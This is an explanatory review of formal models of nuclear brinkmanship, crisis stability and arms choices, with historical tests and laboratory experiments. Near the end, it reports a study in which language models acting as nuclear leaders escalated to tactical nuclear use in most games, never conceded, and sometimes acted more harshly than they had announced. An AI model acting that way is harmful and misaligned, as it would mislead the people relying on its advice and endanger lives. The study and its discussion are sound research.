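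The general proof rests on the fact that any government could copy the behaviour of a tougher or softer one. Let one government have a disaster loss of D₁ and another a larger loss of D₂. The first chooses a strategy with a risk r₁ and an average payoff v₁ from everything except disaster, and the second chooses r₂ and v₂. Since neither wants to switch to the other's strategy,

v₁ − r₁D₁ ≥ v₂ − r₂D₁

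v₂ − r₂D₂ ≥ v₁ − r₁D₂

Adding these inequalities gives (r₁ − r₂)(D₂ − D₁) ≥ 0. Because D₂ is larger than D₁, r₁ must be at least as large as r₂. This holds regardless of who makes offers, who bluffs or how long the crisis lasts.

This is compatible with the example in which B loses. Kenkel and Schram compare a government with a tougher or softer version of itself, facing the same rival with the same expectations. They do not claim that the more resolute of two rivals will win. As they predict, B would have stood firm if its D had been 1 instead of 2. They define resolve only by how a government values war, whereas Powell's definition also depends on W and L.

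In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell again described crises as contests of resolve. According to Kenkel and Schram, every model in that book where escalation depends on chance has the pattern they describe. They group Nalebuff's (1986) *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* with these models and classify it as pure brinkmanship, meaning that the only downside to a government of creating a risk is the risk itself.

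### When correcting a mistake makes a crisis more dangerous

In Powell's 1988 model, reducing the two sides' misperceptions of each other can make a crisis less stable.

Suppose that in the one-day example each side believes its rival's D lies between 0 and 5, when it really lies between 0 and 10. Both then overestimate how tough the other is. Each expects its rival to stand firm about 45% of the time, and stands firm itself only if its own D is below 2.24. In fact each stands firm only 22% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 5%. If both learn the true range, the threshold rises to 3.16 and the chance of disaster doubles to 10%.

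If each side instead underestimates the other's toughness, believing that its rival's D could be as high as 20, both hold on too readily and the chance of disaster is 20%. Correcting that mistake would halve that chance. Dixit and colleagues think that both sides in the 1962 missile crisis began by greatly underestimating each other. If so, better information would have made the crisis safer.

Powell also finds that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. He finds that crises over severe conflicts of interest are less likely than crises over milder ones, perhaps because a government hesitates to challenge a rival it expects to fight hard.

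### What a rival learns when a government gives way

In the day-by-day model, a government that gives way loses L and faces no further consequences. If more disputes are to come, the rival also learns something from the concession that it can use next time.

In *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, Hwang (2025) studies brinkmanship between two parties that bargain repeatedly. One makes proposals, and if the other rejects a proposal, both get nothing for that round. A proposer who likes risk may begin with a harsh offer that only a weak opponent would accept. But accepting reveals the opponent's weakness and leads to harsh offers from then on, so the opponent won't accept without compensation for those future losses. Hwang therefore concludes that brinkmanship will probably fail, and points to American fights over the debt limit, most of which end with little change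 to the status quo.

Weak governments have the most to gain from looking tough, so a rival could take a show of force as a sign of weakness. O'Neill describes a model by Nalebuff in which, while others watch, a government decides whether to take an action that will do it some harm. In one equilibrium, governments that lose little by acting do so, and observers rightly take action as a sign of strength. In another, no government acts, because observers would think it was weak and eager to prove itself. Nalebuff rules out the second equilibrium because a government with a great deal to lose by acting would end up worse off whatever observers thought. Observers therefore have no good reason to suspect that a government that acts is weak.

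O'Neill doubts that models of repeated bargaining and reputation fit international crises. The issues and officials change from one crisis to the next, and nobody can repeat a nuclear war. This is a reasonable objection to applying Hwang's model to the missile crisis, though Kennedy was thinking about the next dispute. He feared that if he accepted the missiles in Cuba, the Soviets would use them to force the United States and its allies out of West Berlin. Khrushchev was in fact planning to travel to New York that November and issue an ultimatum over Berlin.

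## How to model risk that rises as a side effect of trying to win

In the crises described so far, danger is useful to a government only because it frightens the rival. Kenkel and Schram argue that much of the nuclear era was different. Western governments that arm Ukraine accept some risk of a wider war, for example because a Russian general might strike supply lines in NATO countries. They send weapons to help Ukraine fight, not in the hope that Russia will find this risk unbearable, and would presumably prefer the same military benefit without the risk.

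Powell calls this situation the power-risk trade-off, in which the effort that improves a side's odds of winning also raises the chance of disaster. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, a 2012 lecture at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, he said that states often face this trade-off in real crises.

Effort also reduces a government's payoff directly, which can reverse the usual link between resolve and risk. Kenkel and Schram show this by modifying their earlier example. The policy with a 5% risk of war is now a small operation, the one with a 20% risk is a large operation, and mounting either reduces the government's payoff. War would reduce a tough government's payoff by 0.1 and a softer one's by 0.3. Mounting the large operation instead of the small one reduces the tough government's payoff by a further 0.3, but the softer government's by only 0.05. The tough government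 therefore does better with the small operation and the softer government with the large one, so the softer government runs four times the risk of war even though it would lose more from one.

This reversal happens only if the disaster is fairly mild. If the two governments would instead lose 1 and 2 from war, both would choose the small operation. When disaster would be ruinous, differences in the cost of effort can outweigh the fear of disaster only if the extra effort adds little risk.

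### When more force means more danger

In Powell's 2015 model, a challenger first decides how much military force to bring. More force gives it a better chance of winning if events stay under control, but also raises the range of risk the defender can choose from. The defender then bids a level of risk within that range, and the challenger either quits or stands firm (Powell 2015, online appendix).

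The critical-risk formula needs a small change here, because a challenger that stands firm and avoids disaster may still lose the fight. Let q be its chance of winning if no disaster occurs, and suppose that losing the fight is as bad as giving way. Standing firm is worth

(1 − r)[qW − (1 − q)L] − rD

and this is at least as good as −L when

r ≤ q(W + L) / [q(W + L) + D − L]

If q is 100%, this is the earlier formula. A stronger challenger will run more risk because it is more likely to gain something by doing so.

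The table shows a simplified example, with numbers that are not Powell's. W and L are each 1, and D is 10. A challenger that leaves the status quo alone gets 0.

| Force | Chance of winning | Risk the defender can choose | Challenger's critical risk | Value of standing firm at the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% to 1% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Medium | 70% | 1% to 10% | 13.5% | 0.30 |
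| Large | 90% | 3% to 30% | 16.7% | 0.48 |

Suppose the defender is resolute enough to run a 20% risk to avoid losing. If the challenger brings the large force, the defender can raise the risk to 20%. That is more than the challenger will accept, so the challenger quits and loses 1. If the challenger brings the medium force, the defender can't raise the risk above 10%, which is too little to make the challenger quit. The defender then has no reason to raise the risk at all, so it stays at 1%, and the challenger's expected payoff is 0.30.

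Against a defender that would run no more than a 5% risk, the challenger does best with the large force. When it doesn't know which kind of defender it faces, and neither kind bluffs, it should bring the large force only if the chance that the defender is resolute is below about 12%. This is how Powell reaches one of his main results, that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. Extra force would help the challenger win the fight, but it would also let the defender scare it out of fighting.

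In this model, the challenger's army creates risk as a side effect, and the challenger would remove that risk if it could. A resolute defender would want to keep it, because the risk lets the defender signal its resolve.

In the lecture, Powell added that a challenger known to be more resolute keeps adding force until the better odds of winning no longer justify the extra risk. When it is uncertain which side is more resolute, the challenger may bring a lot of force, and both sides may run a high risk of losing control.

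### The stability-instability paradox

Strategists have argued since the 1950s and 1960s that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. If each side could retaliate even after a nuclear attack, neither would expect the other to start a nuclear war, so both might feel freer to fight a conventional one. This is the stability-instability paradox, which scholars usually associate with Glenn Snyder.

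Powell measures stability by how steeply risk rises with force. If the lowest risk with the large force in the example were 6% instead of 3%, that force would be worth only 0.15 to the challenger, so the challenger would bring the medium force even against an irresolute defender. The less stable nuclear balance would make a big conventional war less likely and a smaller one more likely, as Powell finds.

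The traditional argument and Powell's model both predict fewer large conventional wars when the nuclear balance is unstable, but they differ about small ones. In the traditional argument, fear of nuclear war discourages conventional fighting in general. In Powell's model, some of the fighting moves to a lower level, because a challenger can reduce the danger by using less force.

### When danger builds up with time

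In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025), the risk that a conventional war between nuclear powers turns nuclear rises the longer the war lasts. A longer war leaves more time for a faulty warning system to trigger escalation, or for one side to provoke it by attacking communications that the other needs to control its nuclear weapons.

Schram models the war with two hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard rate for a nuclear exchange is n. The hazard rate for a conventional end to the war, with one side winning, is

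a / [q(1 − q)]

where q is now the defender's chance of winning a conventional victory and a sets the general pace of the war. The product q(1 − q) is largest when the sides are evenly matched, so an even war ends slowly and a lopsided one ends quickly. Schram cites several studies that support this pattern and one that doesn't.

The chance of disaster is the chance that the nuclear exchange comes before a conventional end. With two such rates, this is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of both:

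r = n / (n + a/[q(1 − q)]) = nq(1 − q) / [nq(1 − q) + a]

Take n = 0.01 and a = 0.1, and measure time in months.

| Defender's chance of winning | Average length of the war | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.4 months | 2.4% |
| 70% | 2.1 months | 2.1% |
| 90% | 0.9 months | 0.9% |

The defender chooses q by arming before the challenger decides whether to act. Raising q from 10% to 50% makes the war longer and more dangerous, but raising it further to 90% brings the danger back down to its level at 10%.

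### Why nuclear risk can require more arms

A defender can deter a challenger only if the defender is willing to fight and the fight would be bad enough that the challenger prefers not to start it. Schram derives the smallest q that meets each condition.

In his model, having the disputed territory is worth W and not having it is worth 0, so L is 0. Fighting costs each side c per unit of time. The defender wins conventionally at a rate of q times a/[q(1 − q)], or a/(1 − q). It suffers a nuclear exchange at rate n, which costs it D. It is willing to fight if what it expects to gain per unit of time at least covers what it expects to lose:

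aW/(1 − q) ≥ c + nD

which is the same as

q ≥ 1 − aW/(c + nD)

The challenger wins at a rate of a/q, so the condition for deterring it is

aW/q ≤ c + nD

or

q ≥ aW/(c + nD)

W, c and D may differ between the sides. A defender that wants to prevent a war has to meet whichever condition requires the higher q.

A higher n raises the first threshold and lowers the second. The next table again uses illustrative numbers. The two sides have the same values, with a = 0.1, c = 1 and D = 50.

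| Value of the territory (W) | Nuclear risk (n) | Defender will fight if q is at least | Challenger is deterred if q is at least | Defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 4.5 | 0.01 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 9 | 0 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 0.01 | 40% | 60% | 60% |

When the territory is worth 4.5, the challenger mainly doubts whether the defender would fight. Nuclear risk makes the defender less willing to fight, so it must compensate by arming more to improve its odds of a conventional victory. When the territory is worth 9, the defender is clearly willing to fight, and nuclear risk helps it by making war worse for the challenger.

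Schram thinks the second case describes West Germany, and especially West Berlin, which both superpowers valued highly. He argues that without nuclear weapons, the West would have needed larger conventional forces there. The first case is closer to Cold War disputes outside Europe. For instance, tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have raised the risk of a nuclear exchange with another power, and the United States might then have needed to send more troops to remain willing to fight. This is a problem for President Eisenhower's policy of relying on nuclear threats instead of expensive armies, because accepting more nuclear risk doesn't always reduce the number of troops a government needs.

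Nuclear risk still makes war rarer in this model. In the example with W = 9, both sides are willing to fight at any q between 10% and 90% when n is 0, but only between 40% and 60% when n is 0.01.

Schram also considers what a defender would do if it could choose n freely. It would raise n when it needs to discourage the challenger and lower n when its own willingness to fight is in doubt. The same government could therefore welcome a safety measure in one dispute and resist it in another, depending on whether the challenger's fear or its own decides the outcome.

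The two models also differ on how a defender can show its resolve. In Powell's model, according to Schram, a defender loses nothing by creating nuclear risk unless war breaks out. An irresolute defender can create as much risk as a resolute one, so a resolute defender sometimes has to go to war to prove its resolve. In Schram's model, a defender pays for its arms whether or not war breaks out. A resolute defender can deter the challenger without a war by buying more arms than an irresolute one would find worthwhile.

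### Restraint at Kargil and speed in Hungary

Powell's model predicts restraint when the trade-off between power and risk becomes sharper, because more force always brings more risk. In Schram's model, a defender preparing for a war it expects to fight may use less force or more, as long as the change shortens the war. A defender that is already strong can reduce the danger by becoming strong enough to overwhelm its opponent.

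This doesn't hold for every defender. Near an even balance, a little more force hardly changes how long the war lasts. Nuclear risk also makes arming less rewarding, because the war may end with nobody getting the territory. In one of Schram's examples, adding nuclear risk lowers the defender's chosen q from about 54% to 52%.

The Kargil War of 1999 fits Powell's model well. Early that year Pakistani troops secretly occupied empty mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. By May they overlooked a highway that supplied Indian forces. India at first sent only infantry to dislodge them. It added air strikes in late May but forbade its aircraft to cross the line. Indian troops captured the important heights in June and early July, and on 4 July Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

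Schram's main example of the opposite behaviour is Hungary in 1956. After a revolution brought a new government to power in Budapest, Soviet leaders considered negotiating, then sent in 30,000 troops and crushed the revolution in about eight days. Schram treats the Soviet Union as the defender and the West as a possible challenger. When Khrushchev's son later asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev said that possibly "they simply did not have time to do so."

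The Hungarian case is weak evidence for this part of the model, because the war whose length matters in the model would have been between the Soviet Union and the West. That war never happened, and the fight that ended quickly was against Hungarians. Schram acknowledges that governments have many reasons to end a revolution quickly. *Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026), a replication of his work, mentions two others that historians emphasise: Khrushchev's political vulnerability at home, and a belief in Moscow that the simultaneous Suez crisis gave it an opportunity to act.

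The prediction about overwhelming force also depends on the formula for how wars end. In his *Appendix for "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), Schram says that if risk always rises with the defender's forces, every result except this one still holds. The replication found his algebra sound apart from a reversed inequality in the appendix. As part of the replication, an agent, apparently an AI system, built a model from only the article's abstract and introduction. In that model, too, nuclear risk can require more or fewer arms. But the model assumes that wars end sooner when the two sides have more force in total, however evenly they divide it, so both sides shorten the war by arming heavily, and neither needs to be much stronger than the other.

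In Schram's model, only the defender can arm, and he says some of his results could fail if the challenger could arm too. This limits how far the model applies to a race. One side can make a contest lopsided by adding effort, but if its rival does the same, they may end up evenly matched again, with both putting in more effort than before.

### Force strong enough to win and limited enough to be safe

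*Threading the Needle*, a 2025 article on conventional threats between nuclear powers, argues that to manage the trade-off, a challenger needs a "Goldilocks option", an operation strong enough to defeat the other side's forces but limited enough to keep the risk of escalation tolerable. The challenger can limit where it fights, what it attacks, how large a force it uses and how long the operation lasts. It also needs to be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack, so that its opponent will accept a small defeat instead of escalating.

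The article identifies thirteen demands between nuclear powers that relied at least partly on a threat of limited conventional success. Five worked, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. At Kargil, India could drive the Pakistanis out without crossing the Line of Control. After militants attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army to make Pakistan stop supporting such groups, but it had no effective limited operation available, and the demand failed. The evidence is limited because the war in Ukraine, which accounts for two of the thirteen demands, hadn't ended, and because it is hard to judge whether an untried operation would have worked.

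The limits on size and time can conflict, because a smaller force may take longer to win. India's army chief at Kargil, V. P. Malik, later said that India came closest to widening the war in late May, when its attacks were failing. India had kept its force small to avoid escalation, but if that force had lost, India would have had to accept losing territory or escalate. So the least dangerous amount of force was probably between the infantry India began with and an attack across the Line of Control.

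### Whether danger grows with time, effort or haste

Anyone modeling this kind of contest has to decide what the danger depends on. In Powell's model, it grows with the amount of force. In Schram's, it grows with time, so a side can make itself safer by finishing sooner. Neither model covers the case where doing the same work faster makes mistakes more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a project takes twelve months and has a 1% chance of disaster each month, so the total risk is about 11.4%. Working twice as fast would finish it in six months. If the monthly risk stayed at 1%, the total would fall to 5.9%. If it doubled to 2%, the total would still be about 11.4%. If it rose to 4%, perhaps because people had less time to check their work, the total would be 21.7%.

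Speed therefore adds to the total danger only if it raises the monthly risk by a larger factor than it shortens the project. Schram's formula doesn't allow for this, because n stays the same however quickly the war moves. He leaves to future research the possibility that rapid decisions raise the risk of escalation, which is closer to what many models of AI races assume.

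## How to test the nuclear models against crises and experiments

Nobody can observe how much risk a government was willing to run, or how close a crisis came to war. A government that wins a crisis looks resolute afterwards, so explaining its win by its resolve may be circular. Officials who worked on the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it was. Researchers have therefore tested the models indirectly, by comparing who won past crises with the weapons each side had, studying how leaders lost control, and putting people and AI models into artificial crises.

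### Whether a larger arsenal wins crises

If Powell's formula is right, a larger arsenal helps in a crisis only if it makes backing down worse, winning better, or war less terrible for its owner.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reported in 2013 that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win crises. He took 20 crises between nuclear powers from the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, and divided them into 52 pairings of a state with an opponent. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads and as a winner if it achieved its main aims. Superior states won more often, even after he allowed for conventional military strength.

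Kroenig's explanation is itself a theory of brinkmanship. A state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war has a smaller D, so it will run more risk, like the country with missile defences in Powell's example. Kroenig's result is compatible with the formula, but it conflicts with the stronger claim that the size of an arsenal stops mattering once both sides can devastate each other.

Leaders don't always reason as Kroenig's explanation requires. In 1962 the United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union, whose bombers could carry about 260. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought this gave the United States an advantage, but Kennedy said of the Soviets, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." Several of his senior officials later wrote that none of them had taken comfort from the nuclear balance.

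The main weakness of Kroenig's study is that it contains little independent evidence. Each confrontation appears twice in the 52 pairings, once from each side, and if one side wins, the other can't. Recoding a few cases can therefore change the result. Kroenig counts India as the superior side in the Kargil War, though he acknowledges that the nuclear balance is hard to determine. India and Pakistan had both tested weapons only a year earlier, and experts disagreed about how many each had and whether India's thermonuclear test had worked. India was also winning on the ground when Pakistan withdrew.

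Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in the same year. They collected more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened another with military force unless it changed its behaviour. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use much force. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than states without nuclear weapons.

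Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for this kind of coercion. The weapons are little use for seizing disputed territory, and a government that used them would face severe consequences, so its target has reason to doubt the threat. They accept that nuclear weapons may still deter attacks.

Their study is weaker evidence about brinkmanship than its size suggests. The data begin a generation before the first atomic bomb, and many of the threats involve at least one state without nuclear weapons. A crisis is less likely to end in disaster for both sides if only one has nuclear weapons. The study tests whether nuclear weapons make a government's demands more persuasive, not whether the more resolute of two nuclear powers wins.

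### Why the two studies disagree

Both results could be true. Kroenig compares nuclear powers with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare governments that have nuclear weapons with governments that don't. They also define success differently, so the same event can support opposite conclusions in the two datasets. Suppose a nuclear state demands territory from a rival with a larger arsenal, and the rival refuses and keeps the territory. Kroenig would count this as a victory for the superior side, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nuclear state.

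It is hard to say who won even the Cuban missile crisis. The United States got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, so it won compared with where it stood when Kennedy learned of them. But the deal that ended the crisis left the Soviet Union better off than before it sent the missiles.

Neither dataset is a random sample of disputes. Crisis models predict that a government that is sure to lose will give way early or avoid the dispute. If so, the crises that do happen are the ones whose outcome was in doubt, and an advantage that settles most disputes before they become crises may seem to matter little in those that remain. Both studies try to correct for this, but any correction depends on assumptions about crises that never took place.

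The mix of crises in a dataset could also change the estimated effect of nuclear superiority. Suppose superiority raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in one kind of crisis and has no effect in another. If half of the crises are of the first kind, the average effect is 15 points, even though the effect in each crisis is either 30 points or zero. If only a tenth are, the average is 3 points, which a researcher could easily miss.

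### When a nuclear crisis is a brinkmanship crisis

Nuclear crises differ in whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. A government might have one if it could destroy its rival's arsenal, feared losing its own to an attack, or planned to use nuclear weapons early to stop a stronger army. These incentives affect a crisis only if leaders notice them.

Crises also differ in how well leaders can control escalation. Leaders have more control if nobody can fire a nuclear weapon without their permission, if each side knows what would provoke the other, and if the two sides can communicate quickly. They have less if conventional forces are likely to run into nuclear ones. Combining the two differences gives four types of crisis.

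| Type of crisis | Does either side gain by going first? | Can leaders control escalation? | What mostly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Little | Mostly | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Yes | Mostly | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces if the crisis escalates far enough | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Little | Poorly | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
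| Firestorm | Yes | Poorly | Nuclear forces | A possible crisis between the US and North Korea |

Schelling's theory fits only the third type well. It requires that deliberately starting a nuclear war would make no sense for either side, but that war could start anyway. If leaders have firm control and nobody gains by going first, there is very little risk of unintended war for a threat to exploit. If somebody does gain by going first, each side also has to worry about a deliberate attack, which is the problem Ellsberg studied when he calculated a government's willingness to launch a surprise strike.

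The Cuban missile crisis meets both requirements. The United States had far more weapons, but it didn't know where all the Soviet warheads were. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy in 1961 that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States even if it struck first. Control was poor on both sides. When an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, the Air Force sent fighters armed with nuclear missiles to protect it, and the pilots were authorised to fire them. Official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours to deliver. American leaders also used the danger as a signal, raising the alert level of their nuclear forces partly because they knew the Soviets would see it.

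Kargil was different because the main danger was that Pakistan's leaders would decide to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan had the weaker army and threatened to use them first if India invaded. When India's army chief said he might have to open a second front, Prime Minister Vajpayee replied, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" India understood that crossing the Line of Control could provoke a nuclear attack, and it stayed on its own side. Leaders and military commanders had working telephone links, and neither country's nuclear forces were near the fighting.

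This changes what we can learn from Kargil about Powell's model of force and risk. India's restraint is good evidence that governments use less force when more would be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they fear losing control, because India would also have held back if it had expected Pakistan to choose nuclear war deliberately. It is also unclear whether the side with more resolve won. Pakistan's willingness to start the crisis suggests that it had more resolve, but it lost when its troops were close to defeat.

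When Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other at Doklam, on disputed land near Bhutan, the two countries had hardly any nuclear danger to manipulate. Both had promised not to use nuclear weapons first and kept them far from the dispute. Each sent soldiers to show it was serious, and neither seems to have feared nuclear war. A model of brinkmanship has almost nothing to explain in such a crisis, even though both sides were nuclear powers.

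This way of sorting crises is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Political scientists have worked through only these four examples, and the last of them hasn't happened. People who classify a past crisis know how it ended, which could influence their judgement of how controllable it was. The two differences can also overlap. A government that fears losing its weapons to a first strike may let local commanders fire them, which reduces its control.

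Leaders can also mistake one type of crisis for another. Pakistan might not have sent its troops to Kargil if it had known that conventional forces, in which India was stronger, would decide the outcome.

### The leader as a source of chance

Schelling's account emphasises what leaders can't control. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott object that somebody usually still has to choose whether to escalate. A Soviet commander had a U-2 shot down over Cuba without Moscow's permission, but this didn't start a war because Kennedy didn't attack in response. Unless a government has built a machine that retaliates automatically, an accident leads to nuclear war only if someone responds with nuclear weapons.

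Pauly and McDermott argue that this reaction is itself uncertain. An accident can make a leader overreact. Humiliation or provocation can test a leader's self-control, and some people have much more of it than others. Leaders may also have to respond to an unauthorized act, and may wrongly conclude that their rival ordered it. A rival can't be sure what a frightened or angry leader will do, so a nuclear threat can work even when both leaders are in firm control of their weapons.

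This directly challenges Powell, who had argued that nothing is left to chance if leaders remain in control and using nuclear weapons would be irrational. It also differs from the "madman theory", in which a leader gains an advantage by seeming irrational. Ordinary emotions are enough for the mechanism that Pauly and McDermott describe, and no leader has to pretend to be irrational.

Suppose a confrontation carries a 20% chance of a serious incident. If a leader would respond to such an incident with nuclear weapons 5% of the time, the total risk r is 1%. If a different leader would do so 25% of the time, r is 5%, even though the weapons, the orders and the chance of an incident are the same. In their model of the missile crisis, Dixit and colleagues assume that both sides know how risky each day is, which is a strong assumption if the risk depends on the temperament of two people.

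Much of the mathematics would stay the same after this change, because a government deciding whether to hold on for another day needs to know the total chance of disaster, whether it comes from a faulty radar or an enraged president. The practical advice is more likely to change. In the critical-risk formula, a face-saving concession helps because it makes giving way less damaging for the rival. If humiliation can also provoke a leader into a disastrous decision, the same concession also lowers the chance of disaster while the crisis lasts.

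The psychological argument is hard to test, because an observer can attribute almost any decision to emotion afterward. Emotion can also make leaders more careful. By the end of the missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both frightened and looking for a way out.

### What people do in laboratory crises

Experiments solve some of the problems of historical evidence. Researchers know the payoffs because they set them, and they can run the same crisis many times, but they can't make a volunteer feel responsible for a country.

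In *Escalation Bargaining* (2011), Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner designed a game that lets players escalate and compared it with an equivalent game of chicken. The escalation game led to wasteful outcomes significantly more often. An outcome is wasteful if at least one player could have done better without making the other worse off, as with a collision in ordinary chicken.

The result contradicted their analysis of how rational players would behave, and they looked to psychology for an explanation. But rational players can also produce more disasters when a crisis has more steps, as in the earlier two-day example, where neither side knew the other's D. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chicken is a poor substitute for a crisis that builds gradually, but it doesn't rule out every explanation based on rational play.

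Governments also decide as groups, unlike most laboratory players. *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) studies a crisis much like a hand of poker. A coin toss makes the first side strong or weak, and only that side learns the result. It can concede or escalate. If it escalates, the second side can concede or fight. A strong first side wins any fight and a weak one loses, so a weak side that escalates is bluffing.

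In one of their four games, a side that concedes loses 10 points to the other, and the loser of a fight loses 15 to the winner. In equilibrium, the second side fights 80% of the time. A bluff then has an expected value of

0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 10 = −10

which is exactly what a weak side gets by conceding. The weak side bluffs 20% of the time, which makes the second side indifferent too. The other three games have different payoffs, and in all of them the equilibrium calls for more bluffing and less fighting than in this one.

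Kim and colleagues ran 19 sessions at two Californian universities, with up to 40 rounds in each. People played alone in some sessions and in others joined teams of five that voted without discussion. Some teams followed the majority, while others escalated or fought unless all five members voted against it.

The equilibrium predicted behaviour badly. Across 24 combinations of game, role and type of team, it accounted for only 12% of the variation in how often players escalated or fought. Predicting 50% every time would have been more accurate. Strong sides nearly always escalated, so players did understand the easiest decision. They departed from the theory when deciding whether to bluff or call a bluff.

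A different theory worked much better. It assumes that team members share the same interests on average but differ somewhat in how they see each option. They therefore usually, but not always, vote for the better one, and they expect the other team to do the same. With one number fitted to the data, this theory accounted for 76% of the variation. In 21 of the 24 cases, it also correctly predicted whether players would be more or less aggressive than in the standard equilibrium.

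Voting rules can matter a great deal in such a theory. Suppose each of five members independently has a 20% chance of voting to fight. Under majority rule, the team fights about 6% of the time. If a single vote is enough, it fights about 67% of the time. People may vote differently when they know the rule, and some did. Members of weak teams were less likely to vote for a bluff when one vote could commit the team. But teams deciding whether to call a bluff fought more often under that rule in all four games.

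Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite rule, in which everyone has to agree before the team fights. In the usual account of the Soviet submarine near Cuba, its three senior officers had to agree before they could fire the nuclear torpedo. If each officer independently had a 20% chance of wanting to fire, the chance of firing would have been less than 1% under that rule, and about 49% if any one of them could have fired alone. A model that treats a government as one person can't represent this difference.

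Teams were better than individuals at choosing the most profitable response to their opponents' actual behavior. This did not bring them closer to the standard equilibrium, because the best response to opponents who bluff too much or too little is different from the best response to opponents who bluff exactly as the theory predicts. Dixit and colleagues calculated daily thresholds for 1962 by assuming that each side works out exactly when the other will quit, so the finding is a reason to treat such precise results with caution.

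The experiment tests bluffing more than brinkmanship, because every fight has a winner and none ruins both sides. A player who knows it is strong has nothing to fear from escalation. The teams also had no chance to argue, whereas Kennedy's advisers spent days talking one another out of an immediate air strike.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

AI models can play much longer crises than most volunteers would sit through, and they write down their reasons as they go. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, and each faced a copy of itself in one of them.

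On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then chose their real one without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model had chosen. The opponent couldn't tell that the extra escalation was accidental.

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18% of the time once a side had reached tactical nuclear use. They counter-escalated more often. No model ever used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

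The models differed greatly. In the same scenario, about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it often went further than it had announced once a crisis became more serious, and its opponents failed to adjust.

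GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one of those eight, it behaved with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear strike just before time ran out, and an accident turned the strike into all-out war. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may not be safe with it, so evaluators should test both conditions. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the stories the models were given may explain part of the change.

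These results are direct evidence about three models, although the sample is small and newer models have since replaced them. They are weak evidence about governments, partly because of how the game is scored. The side that escalates further on a given turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a leader who holds back tends to lose ground. Nuclear fighting destroys forces on both sides, but the game ends in mutual destruction only if both leaders choose all-out war on the same turn. In terms of Powell's formula, the loss from giving way is large and D is often small, so even a cautious player would have reason to escalate.

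The instructions also pushed the models toward some of the behaviour they displayed. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, so when Gemini played that leader and wrote that unpredictability was a useful tool, it was at least partly following its instructions. The models were also trained on large amounts of human writing, including the literature on Cold War strategy, which is why they can reason in Schelling's terms. Their doing so is therefore not independent evidence that Schelling was right about governments.

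The clearest reason for doubt is that the language models don't behave like the governments they are supposed to represent. They used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also raises the possibility that governments have been lucky, and that a few more severe crises would have ended their restraint. We can't use the simulation to decide between these explanations without first knowing that a language model under pressure behaves like a national leader.

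Payne doesn't expect governments to let language models decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But armed forces already use AI to analyze intelligence and support decisions, and for these uses it matters less whether a model resembles Kennedy. A leader who asks a model for advice needs to know whether it will ever recommend a concession and whether its advice will change as a deadline approaches.

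## How to model an AI race in which haste creates the danger

In models of nuclear crises, each side decides how long to hold on or how much force to bring. A model of an AI race should instead have each team decide how much care to take. Precautions take time, so a team that skips them is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off between safety and speed. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later researchers have extended its model in several ways.

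### How much safety a leader can afford

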